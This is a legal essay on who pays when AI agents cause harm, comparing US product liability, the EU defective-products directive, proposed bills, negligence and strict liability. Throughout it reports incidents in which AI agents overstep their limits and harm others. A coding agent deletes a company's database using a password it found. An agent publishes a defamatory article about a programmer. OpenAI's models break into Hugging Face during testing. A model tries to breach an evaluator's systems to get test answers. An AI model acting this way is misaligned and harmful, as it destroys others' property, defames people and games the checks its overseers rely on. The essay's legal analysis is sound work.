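Product liability developed around physical goods, and the *Restatement* does not count services as products. A hosted model resembles a service because the customer never takes possession of anything. However, according to UIC Law Library, numerous commentators mentioned in the notes to the *Restatement* wanted courts to treat software as a product.

The best-known decision on AI is *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. The judge ruled that the app was a product to the extent that her claims arose from defects in its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia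 could therefore pursue her claims that the app did not confirm users' ages, that users could not exclude indecent content, and that the designers had given the characters human mannerisms.

The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model behind the app and had taken a substantial part in integrating it. PocketOS might be able to sue Anthropic, whose model ran Cursor's agent, on the same reasoning. It would have to show either that the model itself was defective or that Anthropic had taken a substantial part in building the model into Cursor's product and had thereby made the product defective. Selling Cursor access to a general-purpose model would probably not be enough to meet the second test.

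Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims because users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that those words were speech.

These rulings decided only that the case could go ahead. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and no jury ever heard them. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this case and several others. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reported that the court filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

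Lawyers disagree about how much the decision matters. Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as confirmation that courts are extending to AI an approach they already used for social media. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, raises the possibility that such early victories give claimants false hope. That caution is reasonable because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the settlement means no appeal court will review it.

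The distinction between design and expression should help people harmed by an agent's actions. Deleting a database or breaking into a server does not express an idea, so these cases are in one respect easier than Garcia's. Shambaugh's case would be harder because a published article hurt him. He would have to object to the agent's design rather than the article's words, perhaps by arguing that the agent should not have been able to publish without anyone's approval.

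As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an agent's own harmful action makes it a defective product. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question of who is liable to consumers "wide open".

### Changes by the owner, and losses that are only financial

Manufacturers are generally not liable for dangers that someone else introduced by altering the product in a way the manufacturer could not have foreseen. Almost every owner of an AI agent changes it by giving it instructions, files and tools, and a developer that invites customers to do this can hardly call it unforeseeable. The developer would have a much better defence if an owner retrained a downloaded model so that it no longer refused dangerous requests. The personality file of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh, falls between these two cases.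 The software was meant to have such a file, but the developers of the underlying models did not choose its contents, and the agent may have written some of the file itself.

A claim can also fail because of the type of loss. In *East River Steamship Corp v Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case, the US Supreme Court decided that a business cannot use product liability to recover its losses when a product damages only itself. Most states have a similar rule, and courts are generally reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in tort. They expect businesses to protect themselves by contract.

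PocketOS could answer that its database was not part of Cursor's product, so the agent damaged other property. But courts have disagreed, mainly in insurance disputes, about whether destroying data counts as property damage. PocketOS's customers, which were car rental firms, would have an even weaker claim, because they lost bookings and time when somebody else's database disappeared, and they probably had no contract with Cursor. The product view is therefore most useful to people whom an AI system physically injures, and less useful to the victims of the incidents that have attracted attention so far.

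### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people run it on their own machines or use it over the internet. The developer counts as the manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

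A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it goes on sale. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a developer cannot make a dangerous product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. Bad publicity would not automatically reduce what the public is entitled to expect, which avoids the awkward result of the American consumer test.

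Recital 32 of the preamble closely fits AI agents. It says that a manufacturer that gives its product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should still have to pay when that behaviour does harm. The more convincing reading is that this only prevents a developer from escaping liability because the behaviour appeared after the sale, and the claimant must still show that the product was not safe enough. A broader reading would make any harmful surprise a defect, but recitals help courts to interpret a directive and do not create rules of their own, and article 10 requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

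Claimants get considerable help with that proof. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The defendant may even have to create documents by compiling or classifying what it has. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
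- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

A further presumption applies to complex cases. If a defect or its causal role remains excessively difficult to prove despite the disclosure, the claimant has to show only that it is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to benefit from the presumption. Although the defendant can rebut all these presumptions, a person injured by an AI system would have an easier case to prove in Europe than in most American courts, where the claimant often needs an expert to design a better product.

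Developers keep some defences. A manufacturer of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but a developer generally cannot use this defence if the defect lies in software it still controls or in its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The defence will rarely work for a hosted model, because the developer can change the model at any time.

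The development risk defence is more promising. A developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while the product was on sale or under its control. The outcome depends largely on how a court describes the defect. The developer could have discovered a general tendency to break rules long ago, but it may have a better argument if the defect is a tendency to search unrelated files for passwords when one fails, at least until the first report of an agent doing so. Member states can exclude this defence for particular kinds of product.

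Under the European Union directive, the owner's conduct largely does not affect what the developer owes an outside victim. The developer could not pay the victim less by pointing to the owner's careless instructions, because compensation is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage. It might pay less if the victim was at fault. An owner becomes liable as a manufacturer only by substantially modifying the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. Where the makers of a product and of its component are both liable, the victim can recover the full amount from either.

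Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless its owner used it exclusively for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody used professionally. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not qualify by themselves. PocketOS could not recover anything for its database under these rules, even if it proved an obvious defect.

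The new rules cover products that first go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* says member states have until that date to change their laws. Models already on sale by then remain under a 1985 directive that does not mention software. But if an update or continued learning substantially modifies an older model, the modified version counts as a new product. Developers update their models so often that the older rules may not matter for long.

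In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the member states and the European Parliament to agree on it. Businesses that lose data, and people who suffer only financial or reputational loss, must therefore rely on national law, without common rules to help them obtain evidence. The same applies to anyone who sues an owner for carelessly using an unmodified system.

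### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would classify every AI system as a product and let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous". The last would be a form of strict liability.

The bill would require claimants alleging careless design to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". It defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a developer could not argue that it did not design such behaviour. The definition also makes it harder for claimants to call the behaviour a manufacturing defect. Claimants might avoid proving an alternative by relying on strict liability, because the bill does not specify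 what makes a condition defective under strict liability.

Owners, whom the bill calls deployers, would be liable like developers if they substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters what the system is for or how it works, and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. An owner licensed to use the system would not be liable merely for owning or using it. If the claimant sued such an owner together with a developer that was subject to the court's jurisdiction and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss the owner from the suit on request.

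If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, however, the owner may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed, and can try to recover the money from the developer later. This protects victims, but it could be harsh on a small business that carefully used a foreign company's model. It also gives businesses a reason to buy from developers that could pay a judgment.

The U.S. Senate bill would not make an owner liable for mere carelessness, such as leaving a powerful password where an agent could find it. Victims could probably still bring negligence claims under state law, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

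The bill would count financial and reputational injury as harm, which would remove one of the main obstacles in current law. Its headings refer to harm to businesses, but the section on who may sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A company such as PocketOS might therefore suffer a recognised harm and have no right to claim for it. The bill also judges a design at the time of sale or distribution. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) identifies this as a possible difficulty with systems that keep learning, and raises concerns about fairness because the bill would apply to harm that happened before it became law.

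As of June 2026, the last action on the bill listed by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, was its referral to a committee in September 2025. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The table applies these rules to the three incidents of 2026 and to a hypothetical physical injury, assuming that each victim can identify the developer.

| Victim | American product liability now | EU directive | AI LEAD Act |
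|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian whom a delivery robot injures | Can recover by proving a defect | Can recover, with help in proving the defect | Could recover by proving a ground of liability |
| PocketOS | Doubtful, because its loss was mainly commercial | Cannot recover, because it is a company | Its loss would count, but it may have no right to sue |
| Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into | Doubtful, because OpenAI was testing the models and not selling them in that form | Cannot recover, because it is a company | The same difficulty over who may sue; the design rules also assume a sale or distribution |
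| Scott Shambaugh | Doubtful, because the harm came from published words | Cannot recover for damage to reputation alone | His loss would count, and he could sue |

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, offered American states a draft bill. In *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, Tsalidis proposes treating the most capable general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. California already bars the defence that an AI caused harm autonomously, but Tsalidis's wording is broader and would also rule out the defence that the behaviour was outside the guardrails.

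The developer would stop being the manufacturer only if it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary instructions and routine further training would not count as substantial alterations, so Rathbun's personality file would probably not have protected the developers of its models.

Tsalidis would dismiss owners from the suit less readily than the senators would. Anyone who developed, distributed or used a defective model could have to pay the victim in full if their own conduct was a sufficiently direct cause of the harm. The defendants would then divide the cost according to their contributions, and the court would consider how much each knew about the model's behaviour and risks. The developer would usually bear more of the cost as a result. Contracts that required a customer to cover the developer's share would be void.

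The claimant would still have to prove a defect, but the bill lists many factors for the court to consider. One is whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, given how quickly it acted and whether the action was reversible. Another, for models that work interactively with a person, is whether they allowed the person to approve each action. Both would help PocketOS, whose database disappeared before anyone could have stepped in. Developers would have to keep records of their tests and their models' behaviour for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

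Many of the other factors concern how thoroughly the developer tested the model, monitored it after release and responded to reports of harm. A developer that did all this well would have a good chance of persuading a court that its model was not defective, even if the model did something terrible. In practice, a trial under the bill might look much like a trial for negligence.

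## The view that only careless owners and developers should pay

Some lawyers argue that the owner and the developer of an AI system should pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. In their view, unexpected behaviour by the system does not by itself prove that anybody did wrong. Similarly, a landowner who had a tree inspected regularly usually owes nothing if the tree looked sound but falls on a neighbour's car.

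Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends the principle with the example of car accidents. The law compensates people in an accident only if they can prove that somebody else's wrongful conduct injured them, and Dickinson sees no need to change this rule when a computer is driving.

Negligence also has the advantage of already being the law. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. He quotes California's standard jury instruction, under which a person is negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something that such a person would do. That wording covers both an owner's choice of permissions and a developer's choice of tests.

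### What the claimant must prove

The claimant must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. This is usually easy if the claimant suffered bodily injury or property damage, because people generally owe a duty to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk of such harm. For purely financial loss or emotional distress, American courts recognise a duty only in narrow circumstances.

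Ramakrishnan calls the resulting gap a "remedial black hole". If a developer carelessly fails to test a sales agent and the agent defrauds a customer, the developer owes the customer no duty under existing doctrine. He also imagines a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database without destroying anything. The company spends heavily on investigating and protecting itself, but cannot recover that money in tort. Hugging Face's losses from the break-in by OpenAI's models look much like these, although it could argue that the machines it had to rebuild were damaged property.

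Ramakrishnan would have courts extend the duty so that developers must take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. He relies partly on *Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court upheld a claim that an investment bank had carelessly supervised an employee who defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is more closely connected to the wrong than the bank was, because it made the agent rather than merely hiring it. The comparison works best when the developer had already seen the agent behave this way in its own tests.

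The second element is breach, a failure to take reasonable care. An owner can breach by choosing a system with a poor record for the job, giving it more access than it needs, or leaving it unsupervised. PocketOS left a powerful password where its coding agent could find it. MJ Rathbun's owner told the agent to answer people without asking first, and left it running after its attack on Scott Shambaugh drew complaints. Ignoring a warning is often the easiest kind of carelessness to prove, because the owner can't claim to have been unaware of the danger.

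Monroy advises companies that use autonomous systems to document how they control the risks, even when a system goes beyond its intended limits. Good logs can show what an owner checked and when, but they may also show that the owner saw a problem and did nothing.

How much care is reasonable also depends on who is exposed to the danger. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous car with a hospital patient who does not know that an AI system is involved in their treatment. The patient cannot take precautions, so the hospital has more reason to take them.

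A developer may be careless in testing a model, in deciding who can use it and with what restrictions, or in failing to correct it after reports of harm. A developer that hosts its model can correct it for every customer at once. If it instead lets people download the model, it cannot recall the copies, so it needs to be more careful before release.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that negligence is limited to such precautions. If no known precaution would have stopped the behaviour, he thinks a court cannot find carelessness, even if releasing the model was highly dangerous. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English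 case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), about a cricket ball that hit a woman outside the ground, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

Ramakrishnan has the stronger doctrinal argument. He also found no case in which an AI developer, sued over a model's dangerous misbehaviour, had pleaded that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. But the woman in *Bolton* lost because batsmen so rarely hit a ball that far, and a developer whose model seldom does serious harm could hope to win for the same reason.

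### Connecting the carelessness to the harm

The third element is causation. The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the careless part of the defendant's conduct. PocketOS might have been careless if it had kept no record of its agent's actions, but a record would not have saved the database, which the agent deleted in nine seconds.

The same distinction applies to OpenAI's conduct before and after the Hugging Face break-in. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the break-in, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The delay suggests poor monitoring, but it followed the break-in and so could not have caused it. The unused monitor could have made a difference only if the version available in July would have raised the alarm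 in time.

Weil thinks the requirement to prove that carelessness caused the harm will defeat many claims against developers. A claimant may be able to prove that a developer skipped a round of testing, but not that the testing would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix it. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), a case about a prescription drug overdose, a federal appeals court reasoned that if conduct is careless because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the conduct caused it. Herbosch also compares the problem to medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have helped the patient.

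These precedents help when the developer failed to test for a familiar danger, such as deleting files without permission, but they help less when the behaviour was new, because nobody can say which test would have found it.

Finally, the harm must be of the kind that made the conduct careless, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. Suppose an owner carelessly lets an agent see customers' bank details, and the agent writes a defamatory article about a stranger. The owner's carelessness created a risk of theft, so the stranger's claim would probably fail unless the owner had also been careless in some other way.

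Yao observes that an agent may cause harm in a way that its user did not fully choose and its developer did not specifically foresee. Courts usually require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, so this is less of an obstacle to proving carelessness than it sounds. One could foresee that an agent with a powerful password might delete something important, even without knowing which file PocketOS's agent would search.

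Lior (2024) points out in *Holding AI Accountable* that developers often claim they cannot know how a system reached a harmful decision, although foreseeability is central to tort claims. But a developer that cannot explain a decision may still know that its models sometimes make similar ones. Evidence is needed to determine how much developers and owners can foresee.

### The price of reasonable care

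Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for reasonable care in *United States v Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. He compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Juries seldom do this calculation, but it shows what the negligence view implies.

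In this invented example, a business has an agent carry out 10,000 tasks a year, and one task in 2,000 goes wrong and costs an outsider $50,000. The business can expect five incidents and $250,000 in losses a year. Having a person approve the riskier steps would cost $60,000 a year and prevent four-fifths of the losses, or $200,000, so it would be careless not to require approval. A second safeguard would cost $70,000 and prevent the remaining $50,000 in losses, so it would not be careless to leave it out, and the victims would bear those losses.

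| Precautions taken | Yearly cost of precautions | Expected losses | Total | Is the business careless? | Who bears the losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $250,000 | $250,000 | Yes | The business, if the victims sue |
| Approval step | $60,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 | No | The victims |
| Approval step and second safeguard | $130,000 | $0 | $130,000 | No | There are none |

A court has to judge the second safeguard by what it adds to the first. It costs $70,000 and prevents only another $50,000 of harm, even though the two together cost $130,000 and prevent $250,000 of harm.

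If the business doesn't introduce the approval step, it may have to compensate all five victims, because each can show a four-in-five chance that the step would have prevented their loss. Spending $60,000 on the step therefore saves it up to $250,000 in compensation. The business wouldn't buy the second safeguard under strict liability either, because paying a victim $50,000 is cheaper than spending $70,000. On these figures, the business would take the same precautions under both rules, which differ only in who bears the last $50,000.

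Small changes in the figures can reverse the result. If each incident cost $100,000, or if the second safeguard cost only $40,000, going without that safeguard would be careless. So reasonable care demands more as safeguards get cheaper. The calculation also depends on knowing that one task in 2,000 goes wrong, and a business that has just started using an agent will not know this. The developer may have a better idea, but the rate also depends on each customer's instructions and permissions.

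### Why negligence might suit general-purpose models

Most academic writing on AI liability opposes relying on negligence, and much of it predates foundation models, the large general-purpose models that today's agents run on. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, gives what he calls a qualified defence of negligence. He thinks its flexibility suits models that can do many kinds of work and cause many kinds of harm.

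One advantage of a negligence rule is that it can apply without a sale or commercial distribution, which product liability generally requires. A developer can be negligent with a model it uses only internally, gives away, or fails to protect from thieves. This matters for the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI was testing its models, not selling them.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence can take account of benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly anyone would make the developer pay for the theft just because its model taught programming well. This is a persuasive objection to strict liability for every misuse of a model, but a weaker one to strict liability when an agent misbehaves by itself, because nobody benefits when an agent deletes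 the wrong database. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully drafted strict rule for obvious malfunctions would largely avoid the objection, but he thinks negligence can achieve much the same result.

His third argument concerns disasters too large for any developer to pay for. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with the first and $5 trillion with the second, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, which would save it from bankruptcy. This gives the developer some incentive to choose the safer release, but only if it expects a jury to give it credit for that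 choice after a trillion-dollar disaster.

### Who decides what is careful enough

Doctors and engineers can compare their conduct with established professional practice. AI agents are too new for such a practice to exist, so their developers and owners may not know what a court will expect of them. Until courts have decided enough cases, a small business could be found careless for lacking a safeguard it had never heard of.

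One emerging practice is to release powerful models to selected users first, as Ramakrishnan reports Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to disclose their precautions against serious dangers, and a claimant could point out that a developer had not followed its own published plan. These measures mostly concern catastrophes, however, and are little help in deciding how often an office manager should check an agent's work.

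A company can be careless even when it follows common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost two barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather reports. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owner liable. It reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not avoid liability just by showing that other developers omitted the same precaution.

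Courts could also judge the system by its results. Dickinson describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for everyone who does the same task, human or AI. Courts would then not have to examine how the system works. Ramakrishnan doubts that such comparisons will last. If most members of a profession come to rely on the same model, comparing the model with the profession would largely mean comparing it with itself. Some agents also do jobs that no person has ever done. And an average doesn't show whether a particular owner gave the agent a password it did not need.

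Legislatures could be more specific. Ramakrishnan suggests penalties or extra damages for a developer that causes a catastrophe it might have prevented by taking a precaution that a comparable developer used. Stanciuc reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer pay if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. The bill would specify one danger, but courts would still have to decide what "reasonable" means.

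### Proving carelessness without explaining the model

Even when the standard is clear, it may be expensive to prove that a developer fell below it. Dickinson, who thinks existing law is adequate, admits that opaque systems strain it. His example is a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. The cause may be a programming choice, poor training data or an unforeseeable interaction between parts of the system, and the injured person may have no way of finding out which.

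Ramakrishnan thinks some of this worry is exaggerated. Courts decide cases about driver error without understanding neuroscience, and they can judge a developer by its policies, release decisions and overall failure rates. But claimants will need experts to interpret that evidence. Many of the best-qualified experts used to work for the leading developers, may own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models.

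The old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", could help claimants. It lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens only when somebody has been careless, such as a surgeon leaving a pad inside a patient. Dickinson reports that it was useful in the litigation over Toyotas that accelerated without warning. A federal court let the cases proceed even though the claimants' expert could not identify the exact software fault.

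Ramakrishnan would adapt this doctrine to AI. Under his "behavioral malfunction" rule, a claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. He suggests that a malfunction could be defined as doing what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, violating a clear expectation of safety, or acting against the developer's specific intentions.

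The last definition would cover much behaviour outside the guardrails. The rule therefore weakens the original claim that unexpected behaviour proves nothing, because a jury could find the developer careless from that behaviour alone. A developer could still win with good evidence of its precautions. But under the stronger version, a developer that could not show what precautions it had taken would lose, much as it would under strict liability.

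The rule is less suitable for owners than for developers. An agent's strange behaviour may be a sign that its developer tested it badly, but it is weak evidence of how well the owner supervised it. If either could have been careless, the jury would still need evidence about what each of them did.

### Whether existing law is enough

Dickinson mainly argues against passing new laws for new technologies. He thinks legislators cannot predict how AI will develop, the largest companies will influence the rules, and agencies will be slow to correct outdated ones. In his view, existing legal principles about fraud and harm still apply, and courts can adapt them case by case.

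Defamation is one of his better examples. A telephone company was once liable for misprinting a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear", though it presumably meant no insult. As he explains the law, a defendant who didn't write the words can still be liable for carelessly designing or operating the machine that produced them. A defendant can also be liable for continuing to publish a statement after learning that it is false. If Rathbun's owner knew that the agent's article contained falsehoods and could have removed it, Shambaugh might have a claim under existing law.

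Existing law goes beyond negligence. Dickinson counts strict liability among the options the common law already offers, and calls it a viable path for AI systems that physically injure people. Someone can therefore agree with him that courts need no new statutes and still reject the view that only careless owners and developers should pay.

Herbosch takes a middle position. He thinks AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law needs specific improvements, not an overhaul. One improvement would be to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a developer would be liable even if it had been careful. Ramakrishnan doubts that a flaw shared by every copy of a model can be a manufacturing defect. Herbosch considers only AI that performs specific tasks, so his confidence in existing law may be more justified for a spam filter than for the agents that escaped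 from OpenAI's test.

The Trump administration also prefers existing liability law to new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing law works better. It is unclear what they think that law requires, because Bessent's statement to Congress does not mention carelessness and, taken literally, describes something closer to strict liability. On October 9, 2026, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. A claimant might cite these instructions as evidence of what a careful developer does, but they did not create a right to compensation. Weil warned in October that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable under current law.

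Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages released on March 18, 2026, would go much further. According to a law firm's summary quoted by Ramakrishnan, it would require developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", and the Federal Trade Commission would write the detailed rules. As worded, that duty would protect users but not outsiders such as Shambaugh.

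Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a separate set of claims that Blackburn's draft bill would allow against developers for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties. These would cover financial and reputational harm as well as physical injury. The draft resembles the AI LEAD Act in treating owners as developers if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. Because the draft generally preserves the common law, a merely careless owner could still face an ordinary negligence claim. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the firm described it on March 20.

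Ramakrishnan defends a negligence standard but does not think liability alone is enough. A developer that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence that claimants can use against it, so the threat of lawsuits may discourage it from looking. This is especially worrying because the public depends on developers to discover those dangers. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, but concludes that regulators or independent experts must also be able to check their work before anyone is hurt.

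### The victims of careful defendants

Hawthorne, a practising lawyer, writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care in using AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders, developers and owners have to consider whether negligence is an adequate way to deal with the harm. The question matters to them as well as to victims, because a court or legislature that finds negligence inadequate may replace it with a stricter rule.

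Defenders of a negligence rule can reply that care does not eliminate the risks of driving or surgery either. But drivers mostly expose one another to similar risks, and patients usually consent to surgery and hope to benefit from it. Shambaugh stood to gain nothing from the agent that attacked him, and Hugging Face took no part in OpenAI's test.

Dickinson argues that potential victims should buy insurance, as people already do for car accidents and medical bills. He considers this more efficient than making blameless defendants pay. Insurance may well be cheaper than a lawsuit, and a company like Hugging Face can insure itself against break-ins, but I can't readily see what policy would have covered damage to a volunteer programmer's reputation. Insured victims also pay the premiums, so they bear the cost of a risk that someone else chose to take.

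In the invented example, the business saves $70,000 a year by leaving out the second safeguard, and a stranger loses $50,000. The business could compensate the stranger in full and still be $20,000 better off, but negligence law does not require it to pay anything.

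## The view that developers of dangerous systems should pay without proof of fault

If a blasting company takes every recommended precaution and a piece of rock still goes through somebody's roof, American courts generally make the company pay for the damage, because they class blasting as an abnormally dangerous activity. Some lawyers want courts or legislatures to put the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, in the same class.

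### From a burst reservoir to the modern test

The doctrine began with *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir, and they failed to properly seal disused mine shafts they found under the site. When the reservoir filled, water ran through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had to pay even though he had not been careless himself. Blackburn J held that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to cause harm if it escapes must keep it in at their own risk. He reasoned partly from the old rule about straying cattle, so the doctrine is related to the law on animals. The House of Lords upheld his decision but confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

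English courts have since narrowed the rule. In *Read v J Lyons & Co* (1947), an inspector injured by an explosion in a munitions factory lost her claim because nothing had escaped from the premises. The House of Lords later excluded personal injury. A claim about AI under the rule would probably fail in England.

American courts turned the rule into a broader one about dangerous activities. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, sets out the six factors that the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* tells courts to weigh:

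- whether there is a high risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
- whether the harm is likely to be great;
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether it suits the place where it happens;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The *Restatement (Third)* reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

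The harm must also come from the danger that makes the activity abnormal. In *Foster v Preston Mill Co* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed their young. The farmer lost because blasting is considered abnormally dangerous for its flying debris and shock waves, not for its effect on mink. Scott Shambaugh would have a similar problem if a court considered frontier models abnormally dangerous because they can break into computers or help people make weapons, since the harm from an insulting article comes from neither danger.

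### Applying the test to AI

The main argument for including frontier models is that they remain risky even when the developer has been careful. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues that guardrails are bound to be imperfect because the models are complex, take any input and respond unpredictably. He calls the Hugging Face break-in a perfect example. He also mentions a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that a model it was evaluating tried to breach the institute's systems to find the answers to an impossible test.

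But better care might have prevented the break-in, so it is a weaker example than Porcaro suggests of a risk that care cannot remove. OpenAI had a monitor that it did not run on these tests, and its managers missed earlier signs of trouble. A federal appeals court made a similar point in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. It refused to hold the chemical's shipper strictly liable, because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak and negligence law was adequate to deal with such carelessness. OpenAI could cite this case, but the argument would be uncomfortable for a company whose own care is in question.

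The requirement of physical harm is a bigger obstacle. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for injuries and property damage, not financial loss and stolen data. He thinks they might extend the doctrine, especially where an attack on computers has physical effects, such as cutting off power. As in a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to argue that its compromised machines were damaged property.

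Whether frontier AI is in common usage depends on what counts as the activity. A critic claimed that Weil, the Houston law professor, accepts that AI is very unlikely to fit the doctrine. Weil replied by quoting his own paper, in which he argues that training and deploying frontier models are clearly uncommon because they take enormous computing resources, and that the real dispute will be over the level of risk. He is right about training but less convincing about deployment, because the commentary to the *Restatement (Third)* treats supplying electricity as common even if only one company does it, since its wires reach nearly every home. Developers can make a similar argument about a model that millions of people use.

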